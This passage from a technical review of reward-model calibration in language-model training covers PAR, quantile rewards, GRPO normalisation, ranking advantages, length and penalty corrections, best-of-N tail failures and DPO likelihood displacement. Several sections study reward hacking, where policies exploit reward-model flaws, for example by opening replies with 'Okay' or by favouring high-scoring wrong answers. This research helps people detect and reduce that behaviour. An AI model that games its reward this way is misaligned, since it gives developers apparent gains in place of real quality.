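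When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate under the minimum-maximum rule fell, while PAR's held up. The flattening may have helped, although a larger β might have done the same for the linear rule. PAR hardly raised the win rate of the best checkpoint from any run. Its main advantage was keeping the policy good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

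Fu and colleagues attribute this stability mainly to the value function, which is easier to learn when rewards cannot grow large. They support this with a theorem that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, the limit is one million, so the theorem guarantees very little. A simpler and more useful fact is that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

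The results with other algorithms fit the explanation better. A2C, a relative of PPO that learns a value function but doesn't clip, collapsed with raw scores on two of four base models, and PAR prevented both collapses. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no value function. GRPO also cancels any stretching of the scores, so these runs come close to testing the flattening alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81).

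The forecast σ(r − r_ref) matched the judge's actual win rates up to about 0.8, a gap of 1.4, and became unreliable beyond that. PAR adds less reward for each further increase in the gap, but it doesn't correct the forecasts above 0.8. The reduction is gradual, with the slope of the sigmoid falling from 0.25 at even odds to 0.16 at a forecast of 0.8 and 0.05 at 0.95.

### Quantiles among reference answers

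A stronger correction keeps only a response's position among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt:

q(x, y) = share of reference answers with a score below r(x, y).

*InfAlign* uses this scale. A response's quantile is also its expected win rate against a random reference answer, if the response with the higher score always wins. PAR gives a win rate too, but it estimates how often people would prefer the response. Suppose a response scores 0.01 above every reference answer, and all the reference answers have the same score. Its quantile is 1, because it outscores all of them. PAR gives it a reward of 0.5025, because a gap of 0.01 means that people would be almost evenly divided.

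Applying any increasing function to a prompt's scores leaves their quantiles unchanged. Converting scores to quantiles therefore corrects any offset, stretch or bend separately for each prompt, even if the developer doesn't know which of these faults the reward model has. However, the conversion discards the size of the gaps between scores. If the reference answers are all about equally good, their order is mostly noise, and the quantiles spread that noise over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

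A response also can't earn more reward once it beats every reference answer. In the bread example, the answers scoring 3 and 6 have quantiles of 0.98 and 1.00, so the suspicious answer scoring 6 earns almost no extra reward, but a superb explanation with the same score wouldn't either. Ten reference answers per prompt can distinguish only eleven levels, so finer distinctions require more reference answers and more computation.

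On Anthropic's helpfulness data, *InfAlign* reports that its method achieved a higher raw reward from a larger judge model than competing methods did at a given KL divergence. As with Wang's result, weaker optimization doesn't explain the improvement. The judge was another reward model trained on the same data, so it could share some of the mistakes of the reward model used to train the policy.

### Dropping GRPO's division

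GRPO's scores do not saturate as the policy improves, because GRPO compares each response with a group that improves too. But like quantiles, these scores exaggerate the differences between nearly tied responses.

Li and colleagues tested training without the division. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with scores from an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, and changed only the advantage, to r − mean. The table also shows two variants in which they multiplied the score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group, either in wording or in meaning. The last column gives the number of distinct answers a model produces when asked the same question repeatedly.

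| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Score alone | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Score × difference in wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Score × difference in wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Score × difference in meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Score × difference in meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

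AlpacaEval scores and the number of distinct answers both improved in all three pairs, which is more convincing than a single comparison. The gain in diversity over the plain score is small compared with the diversity lost in training, since the model gave 5.28 distinct answers before training. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, as Li and colleagues' account of noise predicts.

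Dropping the division also changes the effective β, and therefore how strongly training optimises the reward. Li and colleagues don't report KL divergences for the finished models they compare, so the better results could come partly from this change. A cleaner test would divide every advantage by one constant, chosen so that the average size of the advantages matched that of the normalised run.

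### Replacing scores with ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, went the other way and discarded the size of the gaps altogether. Their Group Ordinal Policy Optimization sorts a group of G responses by score and gives the response at rank k, with 1 the best, an advantage of

2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1).

The best response always gets 2, the worst −2, and the rest fall at equal intervals between them. Choi and colleagues reason that because a reward model learns from comparisons, its ordering of responses is more trustworthy than the distances between their scores. Ranks limit the influence of one extreme score. In the bread example, GRPO gives the answer scoring 3 an advantage of only 0.35, because the 6 inflates both the mean and the standard deviation, whereas its rank gives it 1. But ranks also separate near-ties as widely as clear differences, and Li and colleagues' argument about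 noise applies fully to them.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on summarisation and chat with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared the answers of the GOPO and GRPO policies after equal numbers of training steps. GOPO's win rate ranged from 46% to 62% and was above half in most combinations of checkpoint and setting. At the last checkpoint, its average win rate over both tasks and three sampling temperatures was 54% for the 1.7B model, 52.5% for the 4B model and 56.5% for the 8B model. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps on several of the tasks.

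These gains could come from pushing harder. GRPO's advantages have an average square of 1 by construction, and GOPO's have an average square of

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)),

which is 1.7 for eight responses. Choi and colleagues derive this figure themselves and show that the noise in the gradient grows by the same factor. They also observe that the KL divergence rises faster with GOPO. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.3, the square root of 1.7, would make a fairer baseline. Without one, the results don't show that order is better than distance, or that ranks make training steadier. In very large groups, the fixed limits of −2 and 2 could become an advantage, since the largest GRPO advantage tends to grow with the size of the group.

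### When the size of the reward carries the information

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the division can do damage even when the rewards are sound. They trained models to state the probability of an event whose outcome depends partly on chance, without using a reward model. The reward is the log of the stated probability if the event happens, and the log of one minus that probability if it doesn't. The policy's average reward is highest when it states the true probability.

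Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the responses in a group state 0.7 while the other half state 0.9. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25 higher than a forecast of 0.7 if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.15 lower (0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10), so training should favour 0.7. But after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 in either case. The forecast of 0.9 gets the +1 in 70% of cases and the −1 in 30%, so training favours it. Using ranks instead of scores would produce the same error.

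In a synthetic test with 20 categories of event, GRPO pushed forecasts to the most extreme values available, 0.01 or 0.99. The ECE was 0.239 when GRPO divided by the standard deviation of each group's rewards and 0.002 when it didn't. When Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly differed in either test, because forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 both count as a yes. PPO and RLOO, which lack the division, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

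These measurements cover a policy's stated forecasts, so they don't show how a learned reward model's scores behave under GRPO. But they are evidence against assuming that dividing scores by their standard deviation is harmless. How much harm it does depends on how accurately the gaps between scores reflect differences in response quality.

### Corrections that change the ranking

None of the corrections so far would help if the reward model preferred long answers whatever their quality. Since the longer answer already has the higher score, flattening the scale only weakens the preference. A length correction estimates how much of a score comes from length and subtracts it:

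r(x, y) − b(length of y),

where b is a curve fitted to the scores of many answers of different lengths. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use length as the test case in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. "Calibration" here means removing a bias, which is a different aim from matching preference probabilities.

Suppose that, across many prompts, scores rise by one point for every 50 extra words. In the original bread example, response A scored 2.0 and response B 0.5. If A has 100 words and B has 20, correcting for length subtracts 2.0 from A and 0.4 from B, and B now leads by 0.1. But A is longer because it explains how starch recrystallises, so the correction has reversed a sound judgement. The same correction would have been an improvement if A's extra words were padding. We can't tell from the scores alone whether people like long answers for their length or for their content.

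The relation between score and length can also change once a policy starts to exploit it. Fu and colleagues included ODIN in their comparison, which trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality and then uses only the quality output. The policy trained with ODIN wrote the longest answers, averaging 3,672, and had a win rate of zero. ODIN changes how the reward model learns, so its failure isn't direct evidence against corrections made after training. But it shows that removing length bias on existing answers may not prevent it on answers the policy writes later.

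Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published in October 2026, update the correction while the policy trains. Every five steps, their method, Dynalize, gives a large language model 32 recent responses with their scores and asks it to look for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty at a time, in the form of a short written description. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

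r(x, y) − λ × (number of penalties that apply).

With λ at 0.5, one penalty cancels a reward gap of 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Dynalize can therefore reverse the order of two responses. The method drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. Its effect depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling them would halve the relative weight of every penalty.

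Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories, and measured quality with outside benchmarks.

| Task and benchmark | Reward | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, MindEval | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
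| Stories, EQ-Bench Creative Writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The reward-model score kept rising throughout and ended higher than with penalties. In both tasks, the final policy trained with penalties beat the best checkpoint trained without them, so stopping early would not have achieved the same result.

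The language model that proposed the penalties also served as the MindEval judge, which could have favoured the method. A different judge, Kimi K3, gave a similar result, with final scores of 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them. Much of the improvement probably comes from the proposing model's knowledge, which no transformation of the original scores could supply. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on examples of the habits they had found, instead of using penalties, the new policy exploited it mostly through different habits.

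## Does calibration matter when scores are only used to select answers?

Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring response to a prompt, so applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change which response it returns. This holds even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. Temperature scaling could therefore cut a reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 20% to 2% without changing any of the answers best-of-N returns.

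Picking the best of N answers depends only on how a score ranks them, so scores with different units can be compared by the answers they pick. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this to compare OpenAI's reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Each was used to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries. People liked ROUGE's picks much less than the reward models' picks, and the results suggested that ROUGE's picks also got worse much sooner as N grew. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) extends this reliance on ranking to training. It fine-tunes a policy to imitate the output of best-of-N, using a loss that depends on how a response ranks among the reference policy's responses rather than on its score.

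*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses to a prompt correctly is optimal for best-of-N, even if its forecasts are badly calibrated. Reinforcement learning needs more than a correct ranking, because the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

### Selecting across prompts

Developers also use scores to choose training data. In rejection sampling, the policy generates several responses to each of many prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on those that score well. Lambert describes selecting either the top response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In his example of five prompts with four responses each, the second method picks two responses to one prompt and none to another. A similar method keeps every response above a fixed score.

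Pooled rules and fixed thresholds depend on the offsets between prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. Suppose a developer keeps every response that scores above 1.5. The bread answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and four answers to the tax question score 3.0, 2.5, 1.8 and 1.6, so the developer keeps one bread answer and all four tax answers. A second reward model gives the same bread scores but puts every tax answer 2 points lower, at 1.0, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.4. It has the same training loss and picks the same winner for each prompt, but the developer now keeps no tax answers. Pooled selection requires a reward model that correctly orders any two responses, including responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* defines the goal of reward modelling in this way.

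*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested the obvious repair, subtracting each prompt's average score, and found that it made selection worse. The study used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. With raw scores from six reward models, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The study then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, written by two small language models. This left the order within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept responses by 0.07 to 0.33.

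The offsets evidently contained useful information. Some prompts had better answers than others, and a reward model's average score for a prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Three of the models had trained on ratings, which fix a zero point. The other three had trained only on pairs, and centring worsened their results at least as much. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require scores to be comparable across prompts, but a network that uses the same weights for every prompt may learn comparable scores anyway.

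Offsets learned this way are not reliable enough for a fixed threshold. Using half of the HelpSteer prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses. On the other half, it kept between 26% and 35%. On a later dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models.

Preference pairs don't show how responses to one prompt compare with responses to another, but training can add this information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a loss term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained with the term selected responses rated 0.118 points higher, and they did better with all five seeds. They were slightly less accurate at ordering two responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%), so a developer using this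 standard accuracy test would have chosen the worse filter.

It is still unclear whether better filtering produces a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies with DPO on data filtered by raw scores and by centred scores, and evaluations by two judge models showed no difference between the policies. However, neither policy clearly beat the starting model, so the training may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

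### The quality of the highest scores

Best-of-N needs tail calibration, meaning that the highest-scored responses to a prompt really are better than average. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a curve, Q(u), which gives the average true quality of responses at score quantile u among the policy's responses to the prompt. A response at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. On tasks with checkable answers, Q(u) is the share of responses at that quantile that are correct.

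The winner of N responses lies below quantile u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The winner's quantile therefore has density N·u^(N−1), and the average quality of best-of-N is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Raising N moves the weight towards u = 1. The winner comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 4% for N = 4, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256.

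Suppose the share of correct answers rises in a straight line from 20% at the lowest scores to just under 80% at the 99th percentile, then drops to 30% in the top percentile, where answers score highly because of a flaw in the reward model. The last column shows what would happen if the line continued through the top percentile.

| N | Winners from the top 1% | Correct, with bad top percentile | Correct, without it |
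|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 66.0% | 68.0% |
| 11 | 10% | 69.8% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 47% | 55.5% | 79.1% |
| 256 | 92% | 33.8% | 79.8% |

Best-of-N selection is most accurate at N = 11. Adding a twelfth response would gain about 0.38 percentage points by improving on selected answers below the top percentile of scores, but lose about 0.44 by selecting answers from the top percentile more often. At N = 256, the method does much worse than picking an answer at random. Yet the flaw in the top percentile lowers average correctness by only half a percentage point and would barely change pairwise accuracy.

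Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q(u) does. If quality never falls as the score rises, increasing N never lowers V(N). If quality rises and then falls, as in the example, V(N) has a single peak, and a developer can increase N until the results stop improving.

Their *tail statistic* is the average of Q(u) over the highest scores minus the average over all responses. A negative value means that the top-scored answers are worse than average. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the statistic, but the share of top scores it covers does. In the example, it is −19.5 points for the top 1% but +23 points for the top eighth, because the good answers just below the 99th percentile outweigh the bad ones above it. Similarly, we can learn little about best-of-10,000 from a pool of 100 answers per prompt. Gui and colleagues show that no finite pool can rule out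 a decline at a larger N.

### How the reward model's errors limit best-of-N

Whether the top-ranked answers are poor depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues assume that a score is the true quality plus an error, that quality has upper and lower limits, and that the size of the error does not depend on quality. They then ask what can be inferred from an extremely high score.

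Suppose right answers have a quality of 1, wrong answers have a quality of 0, and each score is the quality plus an error. An answer that scores 10 is either right with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely the smaller error is than the larger one, for this answer and for one that scores 100. The Gaussian errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the other two distributions have a scale of 1.

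| Distribution of errors | 9 against 10 | 99 against 100 | Best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 13,000 | about 10^43 | Approaches the best possible quality |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off above the average |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.5 | 1.04 | Returns to the average |

Very large Gaussian errors are so rare that an extreme score almost certainly comes from a right answer. With Laplace errors, higher scores eventually stop being stronger evidence that an answer is right. If half the policy's answers are right, the odds level off at 2.7 to 1, so best-of-N is right 73% of the time however large N becomes. Huge errors are fairly common under the Student-t distribution because it has heavy tails. An error of 100 is then almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the answer is right, and the selected answer is no better than a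 random one. Best-of-N still helps when N is small. With half the answers right, Gui and colleagues calculate that its accuracy peaks at N = 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and between 22 and 24 for five.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reported much the same result from an earlier simulation. Quality kept rising up to N = 65,536 when errors were normally distributed, but never rose significantly above the average when they came from the Lévy distribution, which has an even heavier tail.

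The doubtful assumption is that errors don't depend on quality. A reward model may score plain, correct answers consistently but give wrong answers widely varying scores, depending on how persuasive they are. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N can then fail even with Gaussian errors. As N grows, the selected answer comes from the quality level with the widest spread of errors. If that level is below average, best-of-N ends up worse than choosing at random.

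*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this happens if the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a Gaussian. Let right answers have the higher mean, μ_c, but wrong answers the wider spread, σ_w. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, this value is about 7. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.2 raises it to about 270,000. A moderate difference in spread can thus decide whether the problem appears at once or never matters in practice.

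### Simulations and mathematics problems

Gui and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated scores, with N up to 512. They combined three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality, for a total of 162 settings. The results matched the predictions in the 54 settings where quality was bounded and evenly spread. Best-of-N never peaked early with Gaussian errors, and Laplace errors produced no clear decline. Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom caused a decline at every level of correlation. The theory also predicts a decline with 30 degrees of freedom, but only beyond N = 512. A stronger correlation delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

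Gui and colleagues tested twelve more settings, using Gaussian errors whose size depended on answer quality. When errors were largest on bad answers, best-of-N declined clearly in four of six settings, and in the worst it fell below random choice. In one of the four, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, a measure of how well it orders answers overall (0.5 is chance). These simulations confirm that a reward model can rank answers well overall and still give its highest scores to bad ones. But because Gui and colleagues chose the errors, the results can't show how often real reward models have this problem.

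In a more realistic test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school problems from GSM8K, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset showed a statistically supported decline up to N = 256.

Gui and colleagues also gave the reward models the answers without the questions. Only one combination, Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, clearly failed. Its best-of-N accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 5.97 percentage points by N = 256. The natural explanation is that a reward model can't recognise a right answer without knowing the question. They tested this with two controls, one that replaced the question with a note saying it had been omitted and one that paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

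| What Tulu-3 saw with the answer | Rank accuracy | Top 1% against average | Peak N | Drop by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.74 | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Nothing | 0.58 | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| A note that the question was omitted | 0.70 | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| The wrong question | 0.61 | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point, not significant |

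With the note, the reward model still had no information about the question, but there was no longer a significant decline. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the decline. The answer-only test had also changed the format by presenting the answer as a user message instead of an assistant reply. Tulu-3 may have scored badly because this input differed from its training data.

The marking method may also have contributed. The checker looked for a final answer in a box, which is the standard format for these problems. In the answer-only test, the top-scored 1% of answers were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the rest to contain a box, so some may have been right but in the wrong format. The top-scored answers were also slightly shorter than the rest, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the failure.

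### Public answer pools

The broadest test used PPE, a public benchmark with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following precise instructions and Python programming. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, all on the programming task MBPP+, the four top-scored answers were worse than average.

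| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Peak N | Drop by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically supported rise followed by a fall. A peak at N = 1 means that any selection made the results worse. None of the six ordered the programs much better than chance, and four did worse than chance. These are therefore ordinary ranking failures, which a test of accuracy on code would have caught. None is a real example of the simulated case, where a reward model ranks well overall but fails at the top. Such a case could also go undetected in these pools, because with 32 answers per prompt the tail statistic covers the top eighth.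 In the earlier worked example, the top eighth looked excellent even though accuracy at N = 32 was already 5 points below its peak.

The wrong programs with high scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include documentation. The failures also depended on which model wrote the code. The Llama 3 8B programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13.0 points better than Llama 3 8B's average, while the Claude 3 Haiku programs it scored highest were 12.7 points worse than Claude 3 Haiku's average. All four models that wrote the programs date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current language models and the reward models built to judge them.

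Gui and colleagues then used the tail statistic to choose N. They split each task's prompts in half. If the statistic was negative on one half, they chose the N from 1 to 32 that worked best there and tested it on the other half. Otherwise they kept N at 32. In the six combinations with bad tails, this limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using N = 32. A softer method, which picks randomly among all 32 answers but favours high-ranked ones, gained the same 9.2 points after similar tuning. Over all 65 combinations, the gains were 0.9 and 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

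A limit on N clearly helped in only nine of the 130 half-task tests. Given one test where it helped and one where it didn't, the tail statistic identified the one where it helped 98% of the time and rank accuracy did so 97% of the time, a difference too small to show that either is better. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no marked answers, was right only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. The tail statistic requires marked answers, and a developer who has them can calculate best-of-N accuracy directly for every N up to the size of the pool.

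## Why does direct preference optimisation drift, and what do calibrated losses change?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores a response by its implicit reward, the log ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference policy's (the factor β is omitted here). An error in this score is therefore also an error in how often the policy generates the response, and there is no separate reward model whose scores a developer could correct.

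DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the two bread answers, A and B, have implicit rewards of +2 and −2, so A is 7.4 times as probable as under the reference policy and B is 7.4 times less probable. Under another policy the implicit rewards are −6 and −10, so A is about 400 times less probable than under the reference policy and B about 22,000 times less. The gap is 4 for both policies, so with β at 0.1 both have a DPO loss of 0.51. But the second policy has almost stopped producing the answer that the labeller preferred, an extreme case of likelihood displacement.

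Real training runs drift in this direction. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) plotted the implicit rewards while training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 64,000 prompts with answers scored by GPT-4. Under DPO the gap kept growing, yet the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell below zero. They saw the same pattern when a smaller model learned to summarise Reddit posts. One DPO summary they print breaks down into a single word repeated dozens of times, though a hand-picked example can't show how often this happens.

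*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "likelihood displacement" from Razin and colleagues, who used a simplified model to study how it can arise from the geometry of the model's internal representations. According to this work, the risk is greatest when the chosen and rejected responses are very similar, and the responses that gain probability may be harmful.

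### Why the chosen response falls

DPO's loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down, so it may seem odd that both should fall. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, explain this with the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Let s_w be the gradient for the chosen response, which is the direction in the space of weights that raises its log-probability fastest, and let s_l be the gradient for the rejected response. Any loss that depends only on the two log-probabilities moves the weights in the direction

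d_w · s_w − d_l · s_l,

where d_w and d_l are two numbers that come from the loss. A very small step in this direction changes the log-probabilities at these rates:

chosen: d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l · ρ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖

rejected: d_w · ρ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖ − d_l‖s_l‖².

Here ‖s‖ is the length of a gradient, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Two answers to the same question share much of their wording and grammar, so ρ is usually positive. Pushing the rejected response down then drags the chosen one down too. The chosen response avoids falling only if

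d_w / d_l ≥ ρ‖s_l‖ / ‖s_w‖.

In DPO, d_w and d_l are always equal, so the left side is 1. If ρ is 0.8, the chosen response's gradient has length 1 and the rejected response's has length 1.5, then the right side is 1.2 and the condition fails. With d_w and d_l both set to 1, the chosen log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one at 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. The gap between them widens at a rate of 0.85, so the DPO loss falls even though both responses become less likely.

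Displacement depends on how much longer the rejected response's gradient is than the chosen one's. If both gradients had the same length, the chosen response would become more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the chosen response had the longer gradient, 1.5 against 1, both would become more likely. The rejected response's gradient is likely to grow during training, because DPO keeps lowering the probability of its tokens, and a low-probability token has a larger gradient than one with a probability near 1.

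For the rejected response to become less likely, d_w/d_l must also stay below ‖s_l‖ / (ρ‖s_w‖), which is 1.875 in the example. Chen and colleagues call the range between the two limits the "disentanglement band". It narrows as the two gradients become more alike and closes when ρ reaches 1. This agrees with the finding that similar pairs are the most prone to displacement.

The analysis covers only how one pair's update affects that same pair. In a real batch, updates from other pairs can also raise or lower the probabilities of the same responses, and adaptive optimisers change the direction of the step. Chen and colleagues therefore use the equations to explain the direction of the drift, not to predict whole training curves.

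Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, sets a target for the gap. Its loss is

(gap − 1/(2β))²,

so with β at 0.1 the target is 5. DPO never quite stops widening the gap, while IPO stops when the gap reaches 5. But implicit rewards of +2.5 and −2.5 meet the target, and so do −5.5 and −10.5. The two numbers d_w and d_l are also equal in IPO, so the chosen response falls under the same condition as in DPO. A finite target can limit how far it falls by ending the push sooner, but doesn't change the direction.

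### Two targets in place of one

Cal-DPO, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, gives each response a target of its own. They call an implicit reward calibrated if it equals r/β, where r is the true reward, and they add a squared penalty for any difference between the two. Preference data contains no true rewards, so they set r to 1/2 for every chosen response and −1/2 for every rejected one. With a for the implicit reward of the chosen response and b for that of the rejected one, the full loss is

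−log σ(a − b) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))².

With β at 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5. The policy with implicit rewards of +2 and −2 has a penalty of 3² + 3² = 18, and the policy with −6 and −10 has a penalty of 11² + 5² = 146. This loss therefore differs between the two policies, although DPO's loss is the same for both.

The squared terms that Cal-DPO adds to DPO supply most of the gradient, although Xiao and colleagues present them as a one-line addition. At the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero, the log-sigmoid term contributes 0.5 to the gradient on each response's reward and the squared term contributes 10. Cal-DPO is thus mainly a regression that fits each response's reward to a fixed number, and the regression would work even if the chosen and rejected responses came from different prompts.

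In the gradient analysis, d_w is σ(b − a) + 2(1/(2β) − a) and d_l is σ(b − a) + 2(1/(2β) + b). These are equal at the start, as in DPO, so the chosen response's implicit reward in the example falls at first. But as the rejected response approaches its target, d_l shrinks and the ratio d_w/d_l rises. If the gradients kept the same lengths and angle, the chosen response's implicit reward would fall by about 0.1 and then rise.

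Xiao and colleagues add the same penalties to two other losses. The loss they use for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) is zero once the gap reaches 1/β, which is the distance between the two new targets, so both parts of Cal-SLiC can be minimised together. The parts of Cal-IPO conflict, because the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β) and the penalties are lowest at twice that. With β at 0.1, the combined loss on one pair is lowest at +3.3 and −3.3, a gap of 6.7. Xiao and colleagues report that both calibrated versions outperformed the originals on Anthropic's dialogue data.

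### What Cal-DPO achieved

As intended, Cal-DPO kept the implicit reward of the chosen responses positive and rising on the UltraFeedback and Reddit summary training data, while the reward of the rejected responses fell. The next table gives benchmark scores for the Zephyr model. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about format, GSM8K and MATH test school and competition mathematics, and ARC tests school science. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) combines a loss on the gap between chosen and rejected responses with a term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response.

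| Training | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.21 | 28.13 | 2.04 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 10.49 | 21.76 | 1.36 | 61.26 |
| IPO | 11.52 | 27.14 | 1.25 | 60.84 |
| SLiC | 12.45 | 33.74 | 1.38 | 55.38 |
| CPO | 13.32 | 33.06 | 2.15 | 57.00 |
| Cal-DPO | 21.72 | 34.87 | 2.42 | 63.23 |

DPO lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by more than six points, while Cal-DPO raised it by almost seven. Xiao and colleagues suggest that displacement harms mathematics most because the chosen response is very likely the correct solution, so making it less probable causes the policy to unlearn correct mathematics.

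SLiC's result complicates this explanation. The SLiC loss that Xiao and colleagues print depends only on the gap, like DPO's, but SLiC came within 1.1 points of Cal-DPO on GSM8K. That difference could be noise, since Chen and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.3 points for other 7-billion-parameter models on the same benchmark. SLiC may have done well because its loss stops widening the gap once it is large enough, or because the run used a common version of SLiC with an extra term for the chosen response's likelihood. The "12.5%" gain on MATH over the best alternative is a difference of 0.27 points, also well within the noise. The gain on IFEval, from 13.32 to 21.72, is much larger than either.

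For summaries and dialogue, Xiao and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the supervised model's answers and with the dataset's chosen responses. The table also includes two losses that help keep the chosen response probable. DPO+NLL adds ordinary supervised training on that response, and DPOP penalises the policy for making it less probable than it was under the reference policy.

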